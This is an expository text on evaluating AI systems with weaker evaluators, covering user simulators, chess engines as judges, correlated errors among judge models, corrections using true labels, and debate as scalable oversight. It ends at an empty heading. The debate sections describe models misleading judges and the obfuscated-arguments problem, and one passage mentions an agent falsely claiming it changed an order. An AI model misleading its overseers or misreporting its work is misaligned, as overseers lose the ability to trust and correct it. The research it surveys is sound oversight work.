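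They propose *user simulators*, programs that play the part of a user. Ideally, these could simulate every action a particular user might take when attempting a particular task with a particular system. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents in recommendation, found that the share of papers using agents as simulated users rose from 13.3 per cent in 2024 to 24.7 per cent in 2025.

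In *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025), Balog and Zhai claim that a perfect user simulator, one that "flawlessly replicates human behavior across all possible tasks and contexts", is probably *AI-complete*. An AI-complete problem is as hard as building artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. They offer no proof, but the claim is plausible. Users write programs, plan weddings and argue about contracts while using AI systems, so a perfect simulator would have to do all of this as well as people do.

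The simulator has to match the user, however capable the system under test is, so this requirement does not support the general version of the claim. Even if the system became far more capable than any person, a perfect simulator would be only as capable as the user, and would reproduce the user's forgetfulness and typing errors. A simulated Maria can predict what Maria wants, but only the real Maria can decide that, so someone has to check the predictions with her.

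Balog and Zhai add in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) that a simulator can be useful without being perfect. They compare it to search evaluation, where incomplete relevance judgments seldom change which system scores higher. By the same reasoning, a simulator that gives inaccurate scores may still rank the systems correctly.

Errors in a simulator, like errors in an answer key, are dangerous when they favour one system. Suppose that agent A completes 60 per cent of real customers' requests and agent B completes 55 per cent. A simulator that makes every request a little too easy might raise the rates to 70 and 65, and A would still score higher. But if B's main weakness is handling vague requests, and the simulated customers are never vague, the rates might be 70 and 75, which would put the worse agent ahead.

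### The superuser problem

Language models can hold a conversation about almost anything, which seems to make them well suited to playing users, but Balog and Zhai warn of a "superuser" effect, in which the model knows more than an ordinary person and answers too perfectly. For example, a simulated pupil who already knows algebra would be a poor test of an algebra tutor.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. A model playing a user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer, which a real user who needed help would not know. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39 per cent of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. The smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in role 80 per cent of the time. Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators of users,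 probably because developers have trained them so thoroughly to help.

They then trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. It stayed in role 94 per cent of the time. As an assistant on maths and programming problems, GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did.

Naous and colleagues treat the lower score as the more realistic one. It may be, but they did not have people try the same problems. A simulator can also make an assistant's job too hard as well as too easy, and UserLM-8b often added demands that were not part of the task.

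### How far simulated users mislead

Two studies from 2026 did make the comparison with people. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark (unrelated to Kendall's τ) in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests such as returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent has left the database in the right state.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first varied the model that played the customer while keeping GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent depending on the simulator. They then gave people 18 tasks, spread evenly from those the agent always failed with simulated customers to those it always completed.

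With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, close to its average of 50 per cent with simulated customers. The averages were close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time. The average gap across the levels of difficulty was 15.1 percentage points. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, since the researchers ran each task only five times with simulated customers. An agent that completes a task one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time.

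The simulator also represented some people less accurately than others. The average gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers, and a company testing only on simulated customers would have missed this difference.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and seldom complained when something went wrong. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for people. Stronger models were not reliably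 more realistic, except within OpenAI's GPT series, so better AI alone may not close the gap.

In the same study, people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the program marked as failures. It is hard to say which judgement was right. The program may have rejected acceptable solutions, but the participants could not see the database and may have believed an agent that said it had changed the order when it had not. They were also playing customers from written instructions, so they could not judge success with the authority of someone who really wanted a refund.

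Both studies tested a single agent with people, so they show that simulators misjudge how often an agent succeeds, but not whether simulators would rank several agents wrongly, which is what matters for Balog and Zhai's argument. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined rankings by comparing six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things such as web apps and games. The simulator whose ranking of the agents was closest to the one based on real users' reactions was not the one that behaved most like those users. This supports the idea that a simulator can be useful without being very realistic, although a language model had to interpret the reactions of both the real and the simulated users.

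They also found that existing tests of simulators miss serious faults. They planted ten kinds of fault, for instance by telling the simulated user to approve broken work or favour one agent. None of four existing sets of tests caught more than six, and all four missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranks. Some overall scores were higher for simulated users who accepted broken work. The researchers' own tests caught all ten, but they had designed those tests with such faults in mind.

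As a compromise, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that developers compare agents on many tasks with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from every field. Developers would then report whether the agents rank in the same order both times.

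## Can a weaker judge still rank stronger systems?

Evaluators often need only a ranking. A company choosing between two agents can use a simulator that gets both success rates wrong, as long as it ranks the better agent higher. It is less clear whether a judge can rank contestants correctly when it is worse at the task than all of them. Chess players argued about this in 2006, when a program ranked the world champions.

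### World champions judged by a weaker program

Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, wanted to know which world chess champion had played best. Champions of different eras never played each other, so competition results could not settle the question. Guid and Bratko instead used a chess program called Crafty to examine the moves of fourteen champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, in title matches between 1886 and 2006. Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than many of the champions.

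Crafty looks ahead a fixed number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and values the resulting positions in pawns. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, his doctoral thesis, explains the method. The analysis began at move 12 of each game, because later champions had the benefit of a century of opening theory. From there, Crafty searched 12 plies ahead and compared the champion's move with the move it valued most highly. If it valued its own choice at 0.50 and the champion's at 0.30, the champion lost 0.20 of a pawn. The score was the average loss:

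score = Σ |E(best move) − E(move played)| / number of moves.

The study left out positions in which both moves were valued at more than two pawns in either side's favor, since a player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the best one. Across more than 37,000 positions, José Raúl Capablanca came first with an average loss of 0.101, Kramnik second with 0.107 and Steinitz last with 0.226.

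Many readers objected that Crafty was too weak to judge world chess champions. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested this by making Crafty weaker still, limiting its search to between 2 and 11 plies. The players' scores changed, but Capablanca, Kramnik, Karpov, Kasparov, Petrosian, Botvinnik, Euwe and Steinitz stayed in that order at almost every depth. Capablanca also had the best score in 95 per cent of the combinations of search depth and random sample tested.

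Stronger judges gave similar results. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko describe repeating the analysis with three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. At every search depth, all three ranked Capablanca ahead of a control group of other champions, the group ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Steinitz. A full repeat with Rybka 3, one of the strongest programs of the time, moved Kasparov ahead of Karpov and gave Bobby Fischer a much better result, but left the order otherwise much the same.

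The rankings in the middle of the table were uncertain. The 14 champions form 91 pairs, and the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the scores really differed in only 53 per cent of them. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, point out that the rankings varied with search depth. They accept that the champions at the top and bottom seemed well established, but call Crafty's ability to rank players stronger than itself "counterintuitive" and in need of justification.

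Agreement between programs doesn't prove them right either, since they may all favour the same style. Capablanca stayed in first place with a stronger program as judge, but he liked simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. When Guid estimated how each champion would have done if all had faced positions as difficult as Capablanca's, Kramnik came narrowly first, with 0.099 to Capablanca's 0.101 (lower is better). With the wilder positions typical of Mikhail Tal, Kramnik's lead grew to 0.109 against 0.118.

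### Why a poor referee can get the order right

Guid and Bratko's defence of Crafty was a short piece of probability. Suppose that every position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p and the program finds it with probability pc, and both spread their mistakes evenly over the inferior moves. The program credits the player whenever they choose the same move. This happens if both find the best move or if both make the same mistake, so the program's estimate of the player's accuracy is

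p′ = p·pc + (1 − p)(1 − pc)/n.

In their example there are ten inferior moves, and the program finds the best move 70 per cent of the time.

| Player's true accuracy | Program's estimate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 63.3% |
| 80% | 56.6% |
| 70% | 49.9% |

Every estimate is much too low, but the order is correct. The estimates also don't favour the third player, who is exactly as strong as the program.

Under this formula, each extra percentage point of true accuracy adds pc − (1 − pc)/n points to the estimate, which is 0.67 in the example. The order is right whenever this number is positive, which means whenever pc is greater than 1/(n + 1). In the example, the program only has to do better than picking one of the 11 moves at random.

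In this model, a program that found the best move 20 per cent of the time would therefore still rank the three players correctly, given enough positions. But its estimates for the best two would be 18.8 and 17.6 per cent, 1.2 points apart instead of 6.7, so it would need roughly 20 times as many positions to tell them apart.

The model depends on the assumption that the player's mistakes and the program's are independent. A player's mistake in some position must make the program neither more nor less likely to go wrong there.

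### When the judge ranks in reverse

In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis (2006) considered how Crafty would rank other chess programs. Crafty would come first, since its moves would always match its own choices, followed by the programs most like it. A much stronger program would easily beat Crafty in a game but lose marks for every good move that Crafty had missed. Riis expected Crafty to rank programs rated above 2700 in roughly reverse order of strength. He thought the champions' table showed only who had played most like Crafty.

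Riis gave the example of a bishop move that Kasparov played against Nigel Short in Zurich in 2001. Riis considered it crushing, and possibly the only way to win. Crafty, searching 12 plies ahead, did not rank the move among its top 20 and valued it more than two pawns below its own choice. The game was not in the study because it was not part of a title match, but a program that misses such attacks will underrate players who rely on them.

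Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a weaker judge can rank stronger systems in exactly the wrong order. They show in Proposition 1 that this happens when each question has two possible answers, the judge's answers are used as the answer key, and every system is right wherever the judge is right and on some further questions too.

In a hypothetical test of ten yes/no questions, the judge answers the first seven correctly, system A the first eight and system B the first nine.

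| | Right on questions | True accuracy | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1–7 | 70% | 100% |
| System A | 1–8 | 80% | 90% |
| System B | 1–9 | 90% | 80% |
| Perfect system | 1–10 | 100% | 70% |

A and the judge are both wrong on questions 9 and 10. Each question has only two possible answers, so their wrong answers match and A gets credit for both. B gets question 9 right and loses a mark for disagreeing with the judge. This is the most damaging form of Soboroff's ceiling from search evaluation, because a system loses a mark each time it is right and the judge is wrong.

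Now suppose that the judge and the systems are as accurate as before, but their mistakes are independent. A's expected agreement with the judge is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 per cent, and B's is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 per cent. The order is right again. The judge is 70 per cent accurate in both cases, so we can't tell from its accuracy alone whether to trust its ranking.

The ranking depends more on how the judge does on the questions where the systems differ. A and B differ only on question 9, which the judge gets wrong. If one system correctly answers every yes/no question that the other does, plus some extra ones, the judge will rank the two correctly only if it is right on more than half of the extra questions. Those questions are likely to be hard, and the judge does worse on hard questions than its average suggests.

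Riis may therefore have been right about chess programs, even though Guid and Bratko were largely right about human players. Chess programs of that period worked in similar ways, so a stronger one probably found most of the good moves that Crafty found and added some of its own, like B in the example. Human players choose moves differently, so there is less reason to expect them to share Crafty's mistakes. Guid also notes that the judge only has to be "equally unfair to all problem solvers". Fischer's better result under Rybka 3 suggests that Crafty was not quite equally unfair to all players.

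### High agreement is not enough

Developers often defend a judge model by reporting how often it agrees with experts, but Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with high agreement can still rank systems wrongly. If a judge's verdicts are correct for a share r of a system's outputs, its estimate of the system's accuracy may be off by as much as 1 − r. One system may be overrated by this much and another underrated, so the order is certain only for systems whose accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the judge models agreed with experts 85 per cent of the time. At that rate, the order is certain only for models more than 30 percentage points apart, while leading models often differ by one or two.

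That is the worst case, but two examples on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, show that real judges can also rank models badly. In the first, Llama 3 70B, which was 79 per cent accurate on the test, supplied the answer key for the ten models that led it in July 2024. The resulting order differed greatly from the true one, though it was not fully reversed. In the second, the judge was GPT-4, which was 84 per cent accurate, and the researchers created imaginary rivals to Claude Sonnet by correcting some of its wrong answers. Every rival was therefore better than Claude, but GPT-4's key still distorted the ranking heavily.

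A weak judge does much better when it can compare responses with correct answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) asked nine models 400 trivia questions and gave the judges reference answers. Two of the judges were Mistral 7B, a small model, and a simple program that checked whether a response contained a reference answer. Both often disagreed with people about individual answers, but they ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

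One of the nine models being ranked was GPT-4 Turbo, which is far stronger than Mistral 7B, one of the judges. The judges did not have to know the answers, and each was fairly consistent in how strictly it graded different models. The nine models also varied widely in ability, which made them easier to rank.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A judge model without reference answers must rely on its own knowledge, so it matters whether it makes the same mistakes as the systems it judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, mostly tested on ten-option questions, the figure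 was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it counted the mistakes they shared as correct, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

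Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Two unrelated models that are each 90 per cent accurate will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. The measure therefore takes the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

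where the expected agreement is what unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. It also takes account of which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are. Among 130 models, similarity rose with ability, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

They also tested whether similarity affects a judge's verdicts. Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this arose because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions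 of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B's true score was 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B's was 51 per cent.

Errors in answer keys may explain part of the rise in similarity. When the key is wrong and two strong models both answer correctly, they seem to share a mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes as models improve. Goel and colleagues also note that they have not shown that similarity causes the judges' favouritism. That would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do.

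Work from late 2026 shows that shared mistakes remain common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

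Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why adding a different kind of judge may help less than expected. Suppose that two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and that ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 4 per cent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2 per cent, about twice the rate for independent judges.

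These correlations are realistic. The researchers tested 15 models on fixed claims, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, and the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the same change raised that share slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent, because the share also depends on how accurate the judges are. The paper also cites a finding that nine leading judge models together provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

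Some shared mistakes can be detected without an answer key. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, 61 is the smaller of two numbers in one statement and the larger in another. Only one statement can be true, so two models that accept both share at least one error. When the researchers compared the models' written verdicts, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone showed that at least 11 per cent were. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their verdicts contain no contradiction, and a judge trained to be consistent will make most of its mistakes this way.

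The 2026 studies did not test whether the newest models' mistakes are still becoming more similar. But their results make it unsafe to assume that two language models make independent mistakes when one judges the other without having the correct answers.

### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

An evaluator who suspects a judge of bias can measure the bias and subtract it. This takes some *true labels*, verdicts from experts or another source that establishes the ground truth. The standard method is *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a few true labels with a large number of cheap verdicts from the judge:

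estimate = judge's average on a large sample + average of (true score − judge's score) on a small sample.

Suppose a judge model passes 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. Experts mark another 200 answers and find 70 per cent correct, while the judge passes 78 per cent of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and subtracting 8 from 80 gives a corrected estimate of 72 per cent. This correction has no systematic error however biased the judge is, so with enough true labels it ranks systems correctly, even in cases like the ten questions above.

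The experts could also have ignored the judge and reported their own 70 per cent. The judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise. Dorner and colleagues measure its value by how many extra true labels would have had the same effect. If ρ now stands for the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, the judge multiplies the value of the true labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²),

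even if it marks millions of answers. With a correlation of 0.5, 200 labels do the work of at most 267, and with a correlation of 0.9, of about 1,050. The researchers prove that no other unbiased method can beat this limit if the samples are random, each verdict is a pass or a fail, and the method uses nothing but the scores.

The main theorem applies the limit to judges whose verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers. For these judges, ρ² is at most 0.5, so using one can reduce the number of true labels the evaluator needs by at most half.

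For example, if a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and 90 per cent of the judge's verdicts are correct, the judge has made 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. If it caught every wrong answer but also rejected 100 correct ones, ρ² is 0.44 and the true labels are worth 1.8 times as much. If it missed 50 wrong answers and rejected 50 correct ones, the factor is only about 1.25. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 90 per cent of the time, but its verdicts would give no information about which answers were wrong.

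In the paper's experiments, the gains were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the best possible factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert raters of six chatbots, the factor sometimes came close to two but never reached it.

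Using the judge's degree of confidence instead of a plain pass or fail helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 per cent less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now far behind the best, so the measured gains may differ for current judges and systems, but the theorem does not depend on which models are used.

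The limit depends on how hard judging is compared with doing the task. A judge that makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the system could multiply the value of the labels by up to ten. Dorner and colleagues therefore make an exception for tasks that are substantially easier to evaluate than to do, and for those with plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling each group separately might also help, but in their tests this rarely more than doubled the value of the labels for leading models.

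Later work no longer requires the method to be unbiased. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the system's failure rate together with how often the judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms. They use the true labels to restrict both of the judge's rates to a plausible range. For example, if the judge caught 18 of the 20 failures that experts found, they assume that it catches between about 78 and 94 per cent of all failures. Restricting the rates causes some bias if the range is wrong, but makes the estimate less erratic when labels are scarce.

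The basic version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative. Adding roughly 40 per cent more true labels would achieve a similar reduction, so the method is useful, but the evaluator still needs true labels.

The theorem therefore gives the task version of the claim some support, because a judge loses much of its value once the system is as good at the task as the judge is at marking it. A weak judge can still be part of a sound procedure if some other part can establish the truth for a random sample of outputs. If the experts cannot mark those outputs reliably either, there is nothing to correct the judge with. The theorem also applies to people, so replacing a weak model with poorly qualified human markers does not avoid the problem.

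### Ratings from head-to-head play

Chess players have another way of ranking systems stronger than any available judge, which is to let them play each other. The Elo system gives every player a number, R, and predicts that player A will score on average

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

points per game against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 2800 should score about 0.76 per game against one rated 2600. After each game, both ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and the predicted result, so the favourite gains little by winning and loses more by losing.

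A referee can rank game-playing programs without judging their moves. It only needs to know the rules, including when a game has ended and who has won, so a very simple program can referee players far stronger than any person. The opponents do the difficult part of the evaluation by exploiting mistakes that the referee would not notice. They need not be as strong as the best player either, since a program that beats all the others comes first even if none of them could have found its moves. This is a counterexample to the claim that an evaluator must be at least as capable as the system, whether in general or at the task being evaluated.

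Game results provide evidence more slowly than moves do. Regan and colleagues estimate that an average game provides about 25 moves for analysis after they discard the opening and positions already decided, but it has only one result. A player who is 20 Elo points stronger than their opponent should score about 53 per cent. If no games were drawn, a lead that small would take well over 1,000 games to become statistically significant.

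Ratings also measure success against particular opponents, not the quality of play. Guid discusses historical ratings by the statistician Jeff Sonas, in which Steinitz's peak rating, in April 1876, is level with those of recent champions, although his opponents played much worse than today's masters. A single bad move can decide a game, so two players may get the same results with play of very different quality. If every program in a pool has the same blind spot, none will exploit it, and it will not show up in the ratings.

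A single rating also leaves out how results depend on the opponent. Program A may usually beat B, and B may usually beat C, but C may have a style that troubles A. If the strongest programs draw all their games, as Riis thought might happen one day, their ratings will not show which would do better against fallible opponents.

Game results and a chess program's valuations of moves can be checked against each other where both exist. Regan and colleagues report a test on players at seven levels, from about 2100 to 2700 Elo, with more than 12,000 positions for each level. A statistical model estimated the players' skill from their moves alone, using the program's valuations of the alternatives. Average estimated skill rose with each level, from 1.07 to 1.32 on the model's own scale. The valuations therefore tracked game results, at least for large groups of players.

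Unlike a chess game, most work that people want from AI has no rules that determine a winner. If two models write rival business plans, someone has to decide which is better. Chatbot leaderboards calculate ratings from many such comparisons, made by users or judge models. The voters' mistakes carry over into the ratings, and if most voters share a mistake, collecting more votes will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

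## Can a stronger system help a weaker evaluator judge it?

People voting on two business plans might choose better if someone who understood both pointed out their faults. When AI systems more capable than the voters wrote the plans, the best-informed critic may be one of those systems. The voters would then depend on a critic they have no reason to trust. Complexity theorists have studied a precise version of this problem since the 1980s, in which a weak questioner examines a far more powerful witness who may be lying.

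### Questioning a prover that may lie

In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a *verifier* that has limited computing time, and tries to convince it that a claim is true. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

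The usual example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The relabelling is a certificate that anyone can check. Showing that no relabelling works is harder, since even 20 points can be relabelled in about 2.4 billion billion ways. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but as Rao notes in *Lecture 18* (2024), nobody knew whether two graphs that are not isomorphic always have a short certificate proving that they are not.

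Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive proof in 1987. Their paper, *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991), remarks that nobody had previously known an efficient way to prove such a claim. Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
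3. The prover says which graph the result came from.
4. The verifier checks the answer against the coin toss, and rejects the claim if the prover was wrong.

Suppose the first graph is a ring of six points and the second is two separate triangles. The verifier sends a graph with the lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2. These lines form two triangles, so the prover answers "second". It can answer correctly every time.

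Now suppose both graphs are rings of six points with different labels, and the prover falsely claims they are not isomorphic. After the random relabelling, the graph it receives contains no information about the coin toss. Even with unlimited computing power, the prover can only guess, so it passes each round with probability one half. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

The prover never explains why the graphs differ, but its answers are evidence because the verifier tossed the coin and so already knows the right answer to each question. Someone who cannot taste the difference between two wines could test a sommelier the same way by pouring 20 glasses in an order decided by coin tosses. In search evaluation, researchers created this kind of private information by writing documents to fit known topics.

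### How much questioning can establish

Interactive proofs turned out to be far more powerful than experts had reason to expect. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, results from 1987 suggested that they might add little to ordinary written proofs. In December 1989, Adi Shamir completed a series of rapid advances by showing exactly which claims interactive proofs can establish. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that these are the claims a computer could settle, however long it took, with memory that grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question. One such claim is that the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A single winning game does not prove this, because the first player must be able to win however the opponent replies.

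The method replaces an enormous calculation with a few random checks. Suppose the prover claims to know how many settings of some switches satisfy a rule. Say there are two switches, x and y, each equal to 1 when on and 0 when off, and the rule is that at least one must be on. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 when a setting satisfies the rule and 0 when it doesn't. Its sum over the four settings is 3, but a lying prover claims it is 4.

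The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The correct reply is x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, for an overall total of 3. To support its claim of 4, the prover must send a different formula, such as 2x + 1. The verifier then replaces x with a random number, say 5. The prover's formula gives 11, but the true total is 6. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier chooses from a million numbers, the lie goes undetected at most one time in a million.

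With 100 switches there are more than 10³⁰ settings, too many to add up, so the verifier deals with one switch at a time. A prover that sends one false formula must defend it with another, until only one switch is left and the verifier can do the sum itself.

Shamir's theorem requires a precisely stated claim and random choices that the prover cannot predict. Rao shows that without randomness the conversation adds nothing, because the verifier could ask for the full transcript instead and check it as a certificate. The theorem also allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, so a real AI system might determine that a claim is true but lack the computing power to answer the verifier's questions. It also provides no protocol for claims such as "this plan will make money", which no computer could settle from the plan alone.

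### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to supervise systems more capable than people. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Rewarding the models for winning gives each an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped this would make honesty the best strategy.

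Debate uses an idea from the theory of interactive proofs, that a weak judge can settle a large question by checking a small part of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how small that part can be. Suppose a calculation has 1,048,576 steps, each combining two bits (zeros or ones) into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob either accepts her work or names one step that he says is wrong. If he names a step, the judge reads only 23 bits: 20 for the step's number, one for Alice's result and two for the bits that went into it. If the step was "1 AND 0" and Alice wrote 1, Bob wins, because the correct result is 0.

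If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have made a mistake, and Bob can find it by redoing the calculation. If all her steps are right, Bob has no mistake to point out. The judge trusts neither of them and doesn't need to make random checks, because Bob looks for mistakes instead. Debates of this kind can settle the same class of questions as interactive proofs.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. Their disagreement narrows to one function, then to one step inside it, and finally to which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

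The theory is less reassuring when debaters have limited computing power. A debater may be sure that an argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it, because the argument rests on claims that are too hard to check. The 2025 paper calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and notes that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

As a remedy, the paper has the second debater estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The first debater then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. If neither can find the flaw in an argument, low estimates stand and the argument fails. However, the judge also rejects some sound arguments, when a small change in the estimates would change the conclusion. For example, an argument that needs 100 independent steps to hold is about 90 per cent likely to be sound when each step is 99.9 per cent likely to hold, but only about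 37 per cent likely when each is 99 per cent likely.

### Early experiments with language models

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest early test, which used nine sets of two-option questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, down to the small Gemma 7B. Each judge answered the questions without help, after reading a debate, or after questioning a single *consultant*, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

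Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Consultancy was a weak baseline, since a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time. Debate compared less favourably with direct answering. On questions about an article that only the debaters could see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. But judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

On questions in fields such as mathematics, science and logic, where the debaters had no private information, GPT-3.5 was the only judge that clearly gained from debate. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than when they answered alone, perhaps because Gemma was too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. These models are long out of date, but the pattern suggests that debate works best when the judge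 is moderately less capable than the debaters.

### What happens as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the effect of the capability gap between evaluator and system directly. It treated debate as a game that the judge wins by choosing the right answer. It gave each model one Elo rating for its skill as a judge and another for its skill at misleading judges, and compared both with the model's general rating on a chatbot leaderboard.

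On a test of common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at misleading judges. Both sides of each debate came from equally capable models, so when the side arguing for the wrong answer was more persuasive, so was the side arguing for the truth. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a third, general ability made little difference to either judging or misleading.

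They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all three succeed only 51 per cent of the time. With the best number of steps, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time at a gap of 400 Elo points. At that gap, the weaker player would expect to score about 9 per cent in direct competition. As the gap grows further, the estimate falls towards 50 per cent, which a judge could achieve by tossing a coin.

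The estimate comes from lines fitted to single debates between older models, and nobody ran the whole chain. Still, it shows why one successful step is weak evidence that a long chain will work.

### Newer models as judges

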